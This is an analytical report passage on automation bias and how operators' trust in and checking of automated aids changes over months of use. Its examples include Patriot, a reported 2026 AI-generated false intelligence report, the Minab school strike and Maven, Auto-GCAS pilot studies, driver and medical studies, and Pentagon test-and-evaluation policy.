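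Another reason to doubt that Patriot shows individual operators checking less with experience is that many of its operators in 2003 had probably never seen it succeed in combat. They were fighting 12 years after the Scud engagements, in an army that moves people between jobs quickly. The laboratory participants grew used to an aid by watching it work, whereas these operators had learned to trust Patriot from their training. Hawley's account is better evidence that an organisation can become complacent and pass its confidence on to new crews.

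### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during its war with Iran. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources.

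Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the reported sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
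4. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

No official account was available to compare with this one. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the region, had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

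Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias but acknowledges that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used the AI. It would be automation bias if the analyst let the chatbot's answer replace their own assessment of the manifest. But the analyst might instead have checked the answer against a poor source, or lacked the time or knowledge to check it. It is also unclear whether the analyst had used the chatbot successfully for months or was trying it for the first time, so the case can't support either half of the pattern of trust over long use.

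Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

Unlike the analyst, the people who received the report may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Schuler says that the report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. If they did not know, they were trusting the analyst and the usual review process rather than the AI, and they could not have adjusted their checking to the AI's reliability. A label stating which conclusions came from AI would have made that adjustment possible.

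Someone did eventually check and found the error, so the case is also evidence that people can catch an AI's error at a late stage. It cannot show how many similar reports people catch earlier or never catch.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, although other estimates are lower. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

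President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and later said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's inquiry, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Two people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told CNN it had found that Central Command set the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The agency referred questions to the Pentagon. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but an official told CNN that it needed to look further because the failures went back years (KEYT). In July, critics were still calling for the government to publish the findings.

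#### What part did AI play?

The US military used the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. It includes Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but Defense One (2026) warns against treating Claude as the whole system. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets.

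That does not establish that anyone approved this target because Maven recommended it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed people instead of AI. But the two explanations can overlap, because an officer who approves an old entry because it appears in a trusted database has made a human error by relying too much on an aid.

Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If so, the officials relied too much on the stored information and too little on the alerts. This is nearly the opposite of the usual account of AI in this case, in which people do whatever the software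 recommends.

The officials may simply have been short of time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and could have prepared targets in advance, so this is only a rough guide to the time they had for each. Alternatively, users may have learned to disregard the alerts. If 99 in 100 old entries are still accurate, someone who rechecks them all will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. The word "expediency" fits the first explanation better, but both could be true.

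Investigators also found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that some of the military's systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Checking might therefore not have been enough, because a reviewer could have looked carefully at one system and found nothing to contradict the target, much as the Patriot crew found nothing to contradict the label on the Tornado.

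#### Changes to Maven

Palantir has since upgraded Maven to check the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating, who cites a September Bloomberg report. This could catch outdated entries without relying on a busy officer to respond to an alert. It would not help if the newer information were in a system Maven could not read, because Maven would then review the same outdated data.

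The upgrade could also make officers feel less need to review Maven's intelligence themselves if they know that the system now does so. That would be reasonable if the new review catches most of the errors officers used to catch, but dangerous if it misses them. To assess the effect, the Pentagon would need to know how often officers re-verified old entries before the upgrade and how often they do so now, in addition to how many outdated entries Maven flags.

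## What have studies of months or years of use found?

Operators' trust in a dependable aid usually rises over months or years, but researchers have rarely measured how their checking changes. The fullest military study surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots over three years about a system that stops their aircraft from hitting the ground. By the third year nearly all of them trusted it, although about two-thirds had never had it take control. The clearest evidence on behaviour comes from drivers, who became less attentive after a month of using partial automation.

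### A system that takes control from the pilot

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory to prevent them. The system works in five steps:

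1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path.
3. It compares that path with the ground ahead.
4. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

Earlier systems only warned pilots, who often switched the systems off because of false alarms. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) explains why better warnings would not have solved the problem. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. The results suggested that pilots would consider a recovery a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. But even an alert pilot needs at least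 two seconds to respond properly to a warning. Any warning early enough to be useful would therefore annoy pilots, so the engineers automated the recovery.

They also ranked avoiding a collision third among the system's aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act.

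The Air Force began installing Auto-GCAS in September 2014, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. With that record, we could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one recovery in 550 fails, but only in conditions like those of the tests.

Pilots have no time to check this aid's decision before it acts, unlike operators of an aid that labels tracks or diagnoses faults. Pilots rely on it by leaving it switched on. They could rely on it too much by flying lower or more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

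### The people who tested it

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, studied 15 test pilots before the system entered service. The pilots had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews, and observed test missions and social events.

They asked the pilots to mark their first and current trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability. A diagonal line represented perfectly calibrated trust. The 11 who completed the graph generally began well below the line and ended slightly below it. They called the remaining gap healthy scepticism, which their training encourages. Niedober and colleagues found a similar change among 15 engineers, whose trust grew as test data came in.

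These graphs can't show whether the pilots' trust was calibrated, because the pilots judged both the system's capability and their own trust in it. They also marked their original trust from memory, when they already knew the system had worked. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that its recovery resembled what they would have done themselves.

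Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported being more comfortable at lower altitudes. Some worried that other pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how close they could get to the ground. Others expected the system to help their colleagues but thought they themselves were too good to need it. Overconfidence could therefore lead to misuse if pilots trusted the system too much, or disuse if they overrated their own flying.

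### Three years with operational pilots

In 2015 the Air Force Research Laboratory began a four-year field study of pilots who had not helped to develop the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. The team interviewed pilots, typically for 20 to 30 minutes, and surveyed them separately.

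Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, gives results for three years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and often confused it with other systems. Early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, while others turned it off only when flying in close formation or inspecting another aircraft for battle damage.

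*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), which reports the first-year interviews, found that pilots who blamed the early errors on hardware kept more of their trust. That is sensible if someone can replace the faulty part, but knowing that the fault was in a sensor rather than the software doesn't help a pilot who is about to hit a mountain.

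By the second year, pilots understood the system better, and their trust rose even though they were increasingly concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. In the third year, engineers were preparing a fix, and pilots considered the problem predictable and felt able to deal with it. Test pilots had emphasized false alarms, but operational pilots seem to have tolerated some once they understood them.

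Pilots also gained experience through a feature that let them trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves. Instructors told them to use it in training, so they could feel how the aircraft would behave without first getting into danger.

### Stories about saved pilots

Lyons attributes much of the growth in trust to "saves", in which Auto-GCAS prevented a crash. The best known involved a student who lost consciousness while turning at more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. The system then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb. Aviation Week had published the cockpit video by September 2016, when *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) described the incident as the fourth confirmed save. Lyons calls the video a tipping point and says it became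 "kind of legendary" among pilots.

A video like this is good evidence that the system can work when a pilot is helpless. Pilots also had reason to give it weight, because their own flights gave them little evidence about the system. If 34 per cent of the pilots in the third-year survey had experienced an activation in three years of flying with the system, a pilot could expect one about every seven years. At that rate, a pilot would need about 140 years to see 20 activations, the number of correct diagnoses it took for trust to recover in the spacecraft experiment.

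The number of saves is a poor guide to how often the system works, because it does not show how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In the 2000s, Pete Mapes, a military doctor, rejected an earlier analysis of F-16 crashes for a similar reason, because it did not account for how many hours the aircraft had flown. Lyons (2017), in *Trust in Automation Research*, recommends sharing failures as well as successes with pilots.

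Stories can also reduce trust without good reason. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that took an F-16 crash as evidence that Auto-GCAS did not work, but that aircraft did not have the system installed.

### What pilots' answers can establish

The interviews are good evidence of how pilots explained their trust and of problems nobody had thought to ask about. They also revealed some reliance behaviour, such as units flying with the system off. But the interviews can't show how often pilots switched it off, or whether pilots flew lower as their trust grew. Pilots may not notice a gradual change in their flying, and may be reluctant to tell Air Force researchers that they take more risks.

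The survey asked whether the system allowed pilots to fly lower. Those who trusted it more were slightly more likely to agree, but the correlations were 0.14 in the first year and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither was statistically significant. Even a correlation of zero would not rule out a change in flying, because every pilot might have begun to fly lower regardless of how much they trusted the system. Altitude records from before and after installation would be much better evidence of whether pilots flew lower.

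Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, analysed the first-year survey of 142 pilots for predictors of trust. Belief in the system's performance was the strongest, with a correlation of 0.63, followed by belief in its benefits. By the second year, only belief in performance clearly predicted trust independently of the other factors. However, one of the performance questions asked whether Auto-GCAS was reliable, and one of the trust questions asked whether pilots could count on it to work when needed. Someone who agrees with one will nearly always agree with the other, so the correlation is weak evidence of what causes trust.

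The rise in trust over three years also has several possible causes. The survey sample shrank by nearly half, and if sceptical pilots were more likely to drop out, average trust would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. New pilots may have learned about the system in training and never known the squadron without it. The researchers passed their results to engineers, who improved the system during the study. The change from moderate to near-universal trust is too large to dismiss, but it reflects a community's acceptance of an improving system, so it doesn't show how individual pilots' trust would change if the system stayed the same.

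The optionally piloted aircraft study mentioned earlier has a further problem, because it relied on remembered trust. Three engineers and two pilots reviewed recordings from flight tests spread over three years and drew curves showing how much they had trusted the automation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues report that trust grew slowly during cruise, when the automation flew more precisely than the pilot. During take-off and landing, crews needed more trust before they would leave the automation in control, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged it.

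The crew inferred their trust in the aircraft from signs such as posture and disengagements, so their trust curves aren't independent evidence that trust caused those actions. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the automation drove too slowly, which had little to do with safety. The published curves also cover only parts of single flights, so they don't show how trust changed over the three years of testing.

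### Drivers over days and weeks

Behaviour is easier to measure in cars, because researchers can fit cameras and record ordinary journeys. In 2015 Matthias Beggiato and colleagues published a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives. Trust and acceptance rose quickly at first and levelled off after about the fifth drive. This resembles the early part of the trust curve in the spacecraft experiment, but stable ratings don't show that drivers' attention has also stopped changing.

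Ian Reagan and colleagues measured attention more directly in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). They lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for about a month. Ten had adaptive cruise control only, and ten had a car that could also stay centred in its lane. The researchers looked for signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

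At first, automation made little difference to how often drivers showed these signs. By the end of the month, drivers using lane centring were more than twice as likely to show them as at the start. This is the closest field result to the laboratory finding that people check less as they gain experience with an aid.

But the finding comes from ten drivers of one model of car, and the study did not test whether they would have caught a failure. A driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. Some may also have learned when the automation was dependable and let their attention lapse only on easy stretches. A month is too short to show whether attention would have levelled off or kept falling.

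*Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* found that drivers had fewer collisions as soon as they began using a collision-avoidance system. Their driving, trust and understanding improved further with more use and training. Because the later stages combined practice and training, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, the result shows that longer use need not make people worse drivers, at least when they are taught how the system works.

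### Doctors and users of language models

Long use of an aid may also affect the skills people need to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using an AI that marks possible polyps during bowel examinations. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations done without the AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

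Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. They may have grown used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp, as operators in a cueing experiment might wait for the cue.

The study was observational, however, so the patients or the doctors' workload might have differed between the two periods. It also measured how well doctors found polyps without the AI, not whether they caught polyps the AI had missed. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who find fewer polyps alone are also less able to catch the AI's mistakes. An operator with weaker skills could open every piece of evidence, as many spacecraft participants did, and still be less able to recognise an error in it.

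Software logs provide some evidence about long-term users of language models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compared new and experienced users of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

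The interruptions suggest that some experienced users had stopped approving each step and begun to supervise the work as it went along, which may be a better use of their attention. They would look complacent in a log that recorded only acceptances. The logs do not show whether these users caught more errors, because necessary interruptions are not separated from unnecessary ones. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, in which case the difference between new and experienced users would partly reflect who kept using it.

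### After a failure in the field

None of these studies recorded how closely the same people checked an aid before and after it first failed at work. The Auto-GCAS study comes closest. Its pilots heard about early errors and later trusted the system more, but engineers were improving the system in the meantime.

How an organisation treats a failure may also affect what its members learn from it. Lyons reports that squadrons treated activations as chances to learn. If they had treated each one as proof of bad flying, pilots would have had a reason to keep quiet or switch the system off, and engineers and other pilots would have learned less. One pilot's activation can change the trust of everyone in the squadron who watches the video, whereas a laboratory participant's trust depends mainly on what the aid does in front of them.

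## Why do short operational tests miss these changes?

Operational tests normally take place before an aid enters service, when nobody has relied on it for months. If the aid is reliable, most operators in a short test will never see it fail. Testers can add failures on purpose, but operators who see several failures in a day may treat the aid differently from those who see one a year. Short tests measure other things well, including whether a crew can do its job with the aid.

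### Most operators see no failure

Suppose the air-defence aid is wrong once in 1,000 labels, and each operator in a test handles 200 tracks, or one watch. The chance that an operator sees no wrong label is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is 82 per cent. The better the aid, the less likely operators are to see it fail:

| Aid's reliability | Chance of seeing no error in 200 labels | Labels needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
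|---|---|---|
| 95% | Almost zero | About 60 |
| 99% | 13% | About 300 |
| 99.5% | 37% | About 600 |
| 99.9% | 82% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 98% | About 30,000 |

With the 99.9 per cent reliable aid, a test of 20 operators would cover 4,000 labels and include about four errors. That would give testers a rough idea of the aid's reliability, but only three or four of the operators would encounter an error. Testers would learn how the other 16 or 17 work with the aid when it is right, but not whether they would catch it when it is wrong.

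Operators who do see an error in the test will also see it earlier than most would in service, after at most 199 correct labels. In service, an operator's first error would come after about 1,000 labels on average, or five watches, and more than a third of operators would wait longer than that.

### Each operator has only one first failure

Testers could plant an error so that every operator sees one. But each operator would still provide only one first failure, and would either follow the wrong advice or catch it, so testers would need many operators to tell a real difference from chance.

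In the second spacecraft experiment, about 20 per cent of people with no earlier failure followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen it fail. Testers might want to know whether the same is true of military crews. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, a standard approximation is:

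operators per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.20 and 0.05, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula gives about 73 operators per group. Slightly more exact versions give about 75, and a cautious correction for small numbers of errors raises this to 88. The test would need about 150 operators or more in total.

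The spacecraft experiment compared two groups of 44 people. If the true error rates are 20 and 5 per cent, a repeat of that size would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. With 12 people per group, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Even if nobody in one group made the error, at least five of the 12 in the other would have to make it for the difference to be significant.

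Detecting a larger effect takes fewer operators. About 20 per group would be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 10 per cent. But testers who waited for errors to occur naturally would need far more, because only 18 per cent of operators would see an error in 200 labels. Collecting 75 first failures would take more than 400 operators.

### Two US Army studies of pilots

Two recent experiments at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory had far fewer participants than this. They were laboratory studies, not operational tests, but the participants were qualified military aviators. Both used a desktop simulation in which aviators responded to warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks at the same time. An automated system could take over any of these tasks.

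*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues) compared two ways of handing a task to an automated system. The system either suggested a handover and let the aviator decide, or took the task without asking. The study also compared a simple display with one that gave more information about the system's decisions. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) examined whether aviators' trust predicted how much they used the automation.

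| | Vogl and colleagues | Ranes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aviators | 24 | 17 |
| Average flying experience | 2,590 hours | 2,188 hours |
| Main sessions | Four of 10 minutes | Four of about 5 minutes |
| Reliability of the automation | About 80% | 70% or 90% |
| Trust questionnaire | 9 statements after each session | 12 statements after each session |
| Measures of behaviour | Use of automation, eye movements | Use of automation |

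In the first study, reliability meant the score the automation achieved on a task, not the share of cases in which it was right. Vogl and colleagues set it at roughly a novice's level, or slightly better. So neither experiment resembled long use of an aid that almost never fails.

Both teams made up for their small samples by testing every aviator under every condition. This works well for measures such as workload, because each person provides several comparable results. It would not work for first failures, because each person can experience only one.

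### Operators who are new to the aid

The aviators had thousands of hours of flying experience but knew the automation only from training, practice and the test sessions. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that trust may develop over longer periods and call for longitudinal studies.

Operational testers have the same problem with any new aid, even with experienced crews. In the month-long study of drivers, for example, those using lane centring became less attentive only as the weeks passed, so a test of a few days would probably have missed the change.

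Early results can also be too pessimistic. A test of F-16 pilots in their first year with Auto-GCAS would have accurately recorded their doubts about it, but poorly predicted what pilots would think two years later.

### Rested crews who expect trouble

People in a test usually know that someone is recording their performance, and they may suspect that the testers have planned some errors. Both are reasons to check the aid more carefully than usual. Direct evidence of how much observation changes reliance in military tests seems scarce, so the size of this effect is unknown.

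Participants may also be in better condition than operators on duty. The aviators in Vogl and colleagues' study had slept an average of 7.6 hours the night before, had drunk no alcohol for 24 hours and reported feeling alert. These conditions make physiological measurements easier to compare, but they exclude tired operators near the end of a night watch, who may be the most likely to miss an error.

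Explicit warnings do not guarantee that people will check an aid well. Participants in both the first spacecraft experiment and Thackray and Touchstone's study were warned, but the spacecraft participants caught a much smaller share of the aid's errors. Neither experiment included a group without a warning, so we can't tell how much the warnings helped.

A crowded test schedule could instead make operators rely on an aid more. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a higher workload. If testers fit a month's worth of hostile tracks into one afternoon, crews may accept labels because they have no time to check them. On a quiet watch, the same crews might check every label, or they might stop looking because so little happens.

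Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with discs showed that people report a larger share of targets when targets are common. A test with many missiles may therefore overstate how well the crew would notice a single missile after weeks without one.

### One rating at the end

Trust can reach the same level by very different routes. These invented ratings, out of 10, show three operators during a test:

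| Operator | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All three operators would score the same on a questionnaire at the end of the test. Operator B lost trust after a failure and regained it, so B might now check the aid more carefully than A does. Operator C began as a sceptic and may still be gaining trust. Testers would need the earlier ratings to see these differences.

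Army researchers Vogl and colleagues collected four ratings from each person, but these do not necessarily show how trust changed over time. The researchers changed the display or the type of handover between sessions, and varied the order from person to person. This design was suited to comparing versions of the automation, but not to tracking trust in a single version.

Ratings can also miss differences in behaviour. With the more detailed display, aviators rated the automation's performance 4.0 out of 7 on average when it took tasks without asking and 4.2 when they could decide. But when the fuel task was automated, they spent about 33 per cent of their viewing time on it in the first case and 14 per cent in the second. Individuals varied widely, but Vogl and colleagues concluded that viewing time was more sensitive than the questionnaire.

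They took less viewing of the automation as a sign that aviators trusted it more and that their reliance was better calibrated. That interpretation is questionable when the automation performs only about as well as a novice. Aviators who looked at it less may have been saving attention for other tasks or starting to miss its errors. A test that scores less checking as a success could reward complacency.

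Ranes and colleagues found that trust ratings did not predict how much aviators used the automation. They also found similar use at 70 and 90 per cent reliability, and suggest that aviators considered both good enough. Or five minutes may have been too short for people to learn the difference. With only 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between trust and use.

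### Adding failures changes what testers measure

If an aid hardly ever fails, testers can seed faults to collect more data. But the operator experiences seeded faults as failures of the aid, and so may trust it less.

The Beta model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, and that a failure has five times the weight of a success. After a test of 200 labels, the model predicts:

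| Wrong labels in the test | Trust at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.79 |

With ten seeded faults, an aid that is normally right 99.9 per cent of the time appears to be right only about 95 per cent of the time. In the earlier calculation, where missing an error was as bad as making 500 checks, checking was clearly worthwhile at 95 per cent reliability but not at 99.9 per cent. A sensible operator could therefore check every label in the test but few in service. The testers would then have measured good performance with a less reliable aid than the one the operator will use in service.

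If a test includes ten seeded faults, only the first occurs before the operator has seen the aid fail. Seeing a failure seems to make people check more thoroughly afterwards. If crews talk between sessions, even the first fault may surprise only the first crew.

Seeding a single fault near the end avoids most of these problems, because it cannot affect anything the operator did earlier. But it yields only one result per person, so testers again need about 150 people. They have to choose between many observations of operators who have learned to expect errors and a few of operators who have not.

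### The Pentagon's test office

Larger or longer tests need people to plan them, watch them and analyse the results. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) guides and oversees the Pentagon's operational tests and its live-fire tests, which examine such things as how well a weapon survives attack. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and its director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

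The office had 126 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That month the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered a cut to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, GAO reports. The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but there are now nearly four for each authorised civilian post, up from about two before the cuts.

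Some of the lost capacity is relevant to automated aids. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation closed one directorate whose work included missile defence and another whose work included emerging technologies. Staff also described a shortage of electronic warfare expertise, which matters for any aid that jamming makes less reliable. However, the office created new units for cyber and space.

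Many new systems receive no oversight from the office. Its formal mandate does not cover programmes on a fast-track route to service, and in February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 of them. Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to increase oversight of such programmes. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational testing. GAO warned that problems could go undetected, but Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a fielded system with such a problem.

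Outsiders now also have more trouble finding out how long tests last and how many crews take part. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's public annual reports from its website, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Pentagon called this a security measure. In August, POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that the files were still online but had no links to them, and posted its own copies.

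### What short tests do well

The strongest argument for short tests is that delay can also lead to deaths. Auto-GCAS has saved at least 12 pilots since 2014, so another year of testing might have meant another death. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a general case for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is stronger for warning systems, which address a danger pilots already face, than for aids that can create a new danger by mislabeling friendly aircraft.

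The results of a long test can also be out of date by the time it ends. If engineers update an aid every month, a six-month trial will produce results for several versions, most of which nobody uses any more. A two-day test can at least cover the version that crews are about to receive.

Researchers also have more control in short tests. They can show every operator the same tracks, know the right answer for each one and randomly assign people to different displays. Over months in the field, the missions, crews and software all change, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in reliance.

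The study by Vogl and colleagues shows how useful this control can be. They expected the more detailed display to reduce workload, but it increased workload instead. When they paused the simulation to ask aviators what was going on, aviators who could decide on handovers scored 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 for understanding the situation, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 when the system took over without asking. These differences emerged with 24 people and 40 minutes of testing, and designers can use them before anyone has had time to become complacent.

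A single test can answer some questions. In a test reported in December 2026, one of the Air Force's new drones, which will fly alongside crewed fighters, fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). The successful shot is good evidence that the drone can launch the weapon, but it was not meant to show how closely a pilot will supervise the drone after 100 uneventful flights.

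Short tests can also expose serious problems with human supervision, as Patriot's tests did when crews misidentified friendly aircraft. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. If rested operators who expect errors cannot recognise a wrong label, tired operators who trust the aid will probably do no better, unless practice teaches them what to look for. A good result shows that operators can catch the error, but not whether they will still be looking for it six months later.

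## How could reliance be evaluated over months in the field?

Evaluators could log what operators do with an aid, ask them for brief trust ratings, send observers, plant occasional errors and give the aid to different units at different times. Each method exists, but nobody appears to have combined them for a year in a military unit. Several official and advisory texts call for evaluation to continue after an aid enters service, though most focus more on changes in the aid than in its users.

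### The case for repeated assessment

Razin and Alexander argue that testers cannot assess trust "just once". An aid that uses AI may get worse as conditions drift away from its training data, or better as it learns. Units change their tactics during a conflict and find new uses for their equipment. Operators' trust also takes time to develop, so testers need to reassess operators even when the aid and its surroundings haven't changed.

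A test may cover little of what an operator later experiences, as happened with the Patriot missile system. According to Razin and Alexander, testers had tried Patriot against aircraft before the 2003 war in a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests.

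### What the official texts require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the closest thing to a binding rule for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The armed services must follow it unless the operational test office approves an exception. Operational testing "must extend into operations and sustainment", the years after fielding. Planners must explain how they will evaluate people and the system as a team, list the measures they will repeat after fielding, and write a monitoring plan. The programme manager must decide in advance what would trigger another test.

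Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which is close to measuring whether they catch errors. But the manual calls for retesting when the system, the threat or the environment changes. If a crew gradually stopped checking an unchanged aid, nobody would have to retest them unless the planners had made that a trigger. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a chatbot like the one in the false report about the Chinese ship.

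The Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) summarises a 13-topic framework for human-systems testing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The topics include workload, training and trust. The office recommends measuring users' trust across operational conditions and comparing it with the system's performance. It also observes that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, so test plans should "consider" evaluating both the system and its users after fielding. This clearly acknowledges the problem, but planners could consider such evaluation and decide against it.

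The executive summary of the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) calls for iterative evaluation of systems' growing capabilities. This implies testing the systems repeatedly, but not necessarily their operators.

The National Academies concluded in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Air Force must assess users' trust during testing and after fielding. They also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for measuring how well people and systems work together. They cite the National Security Commission on AI, which wanted testing to be a continuous part of deployment, training and maintenance.

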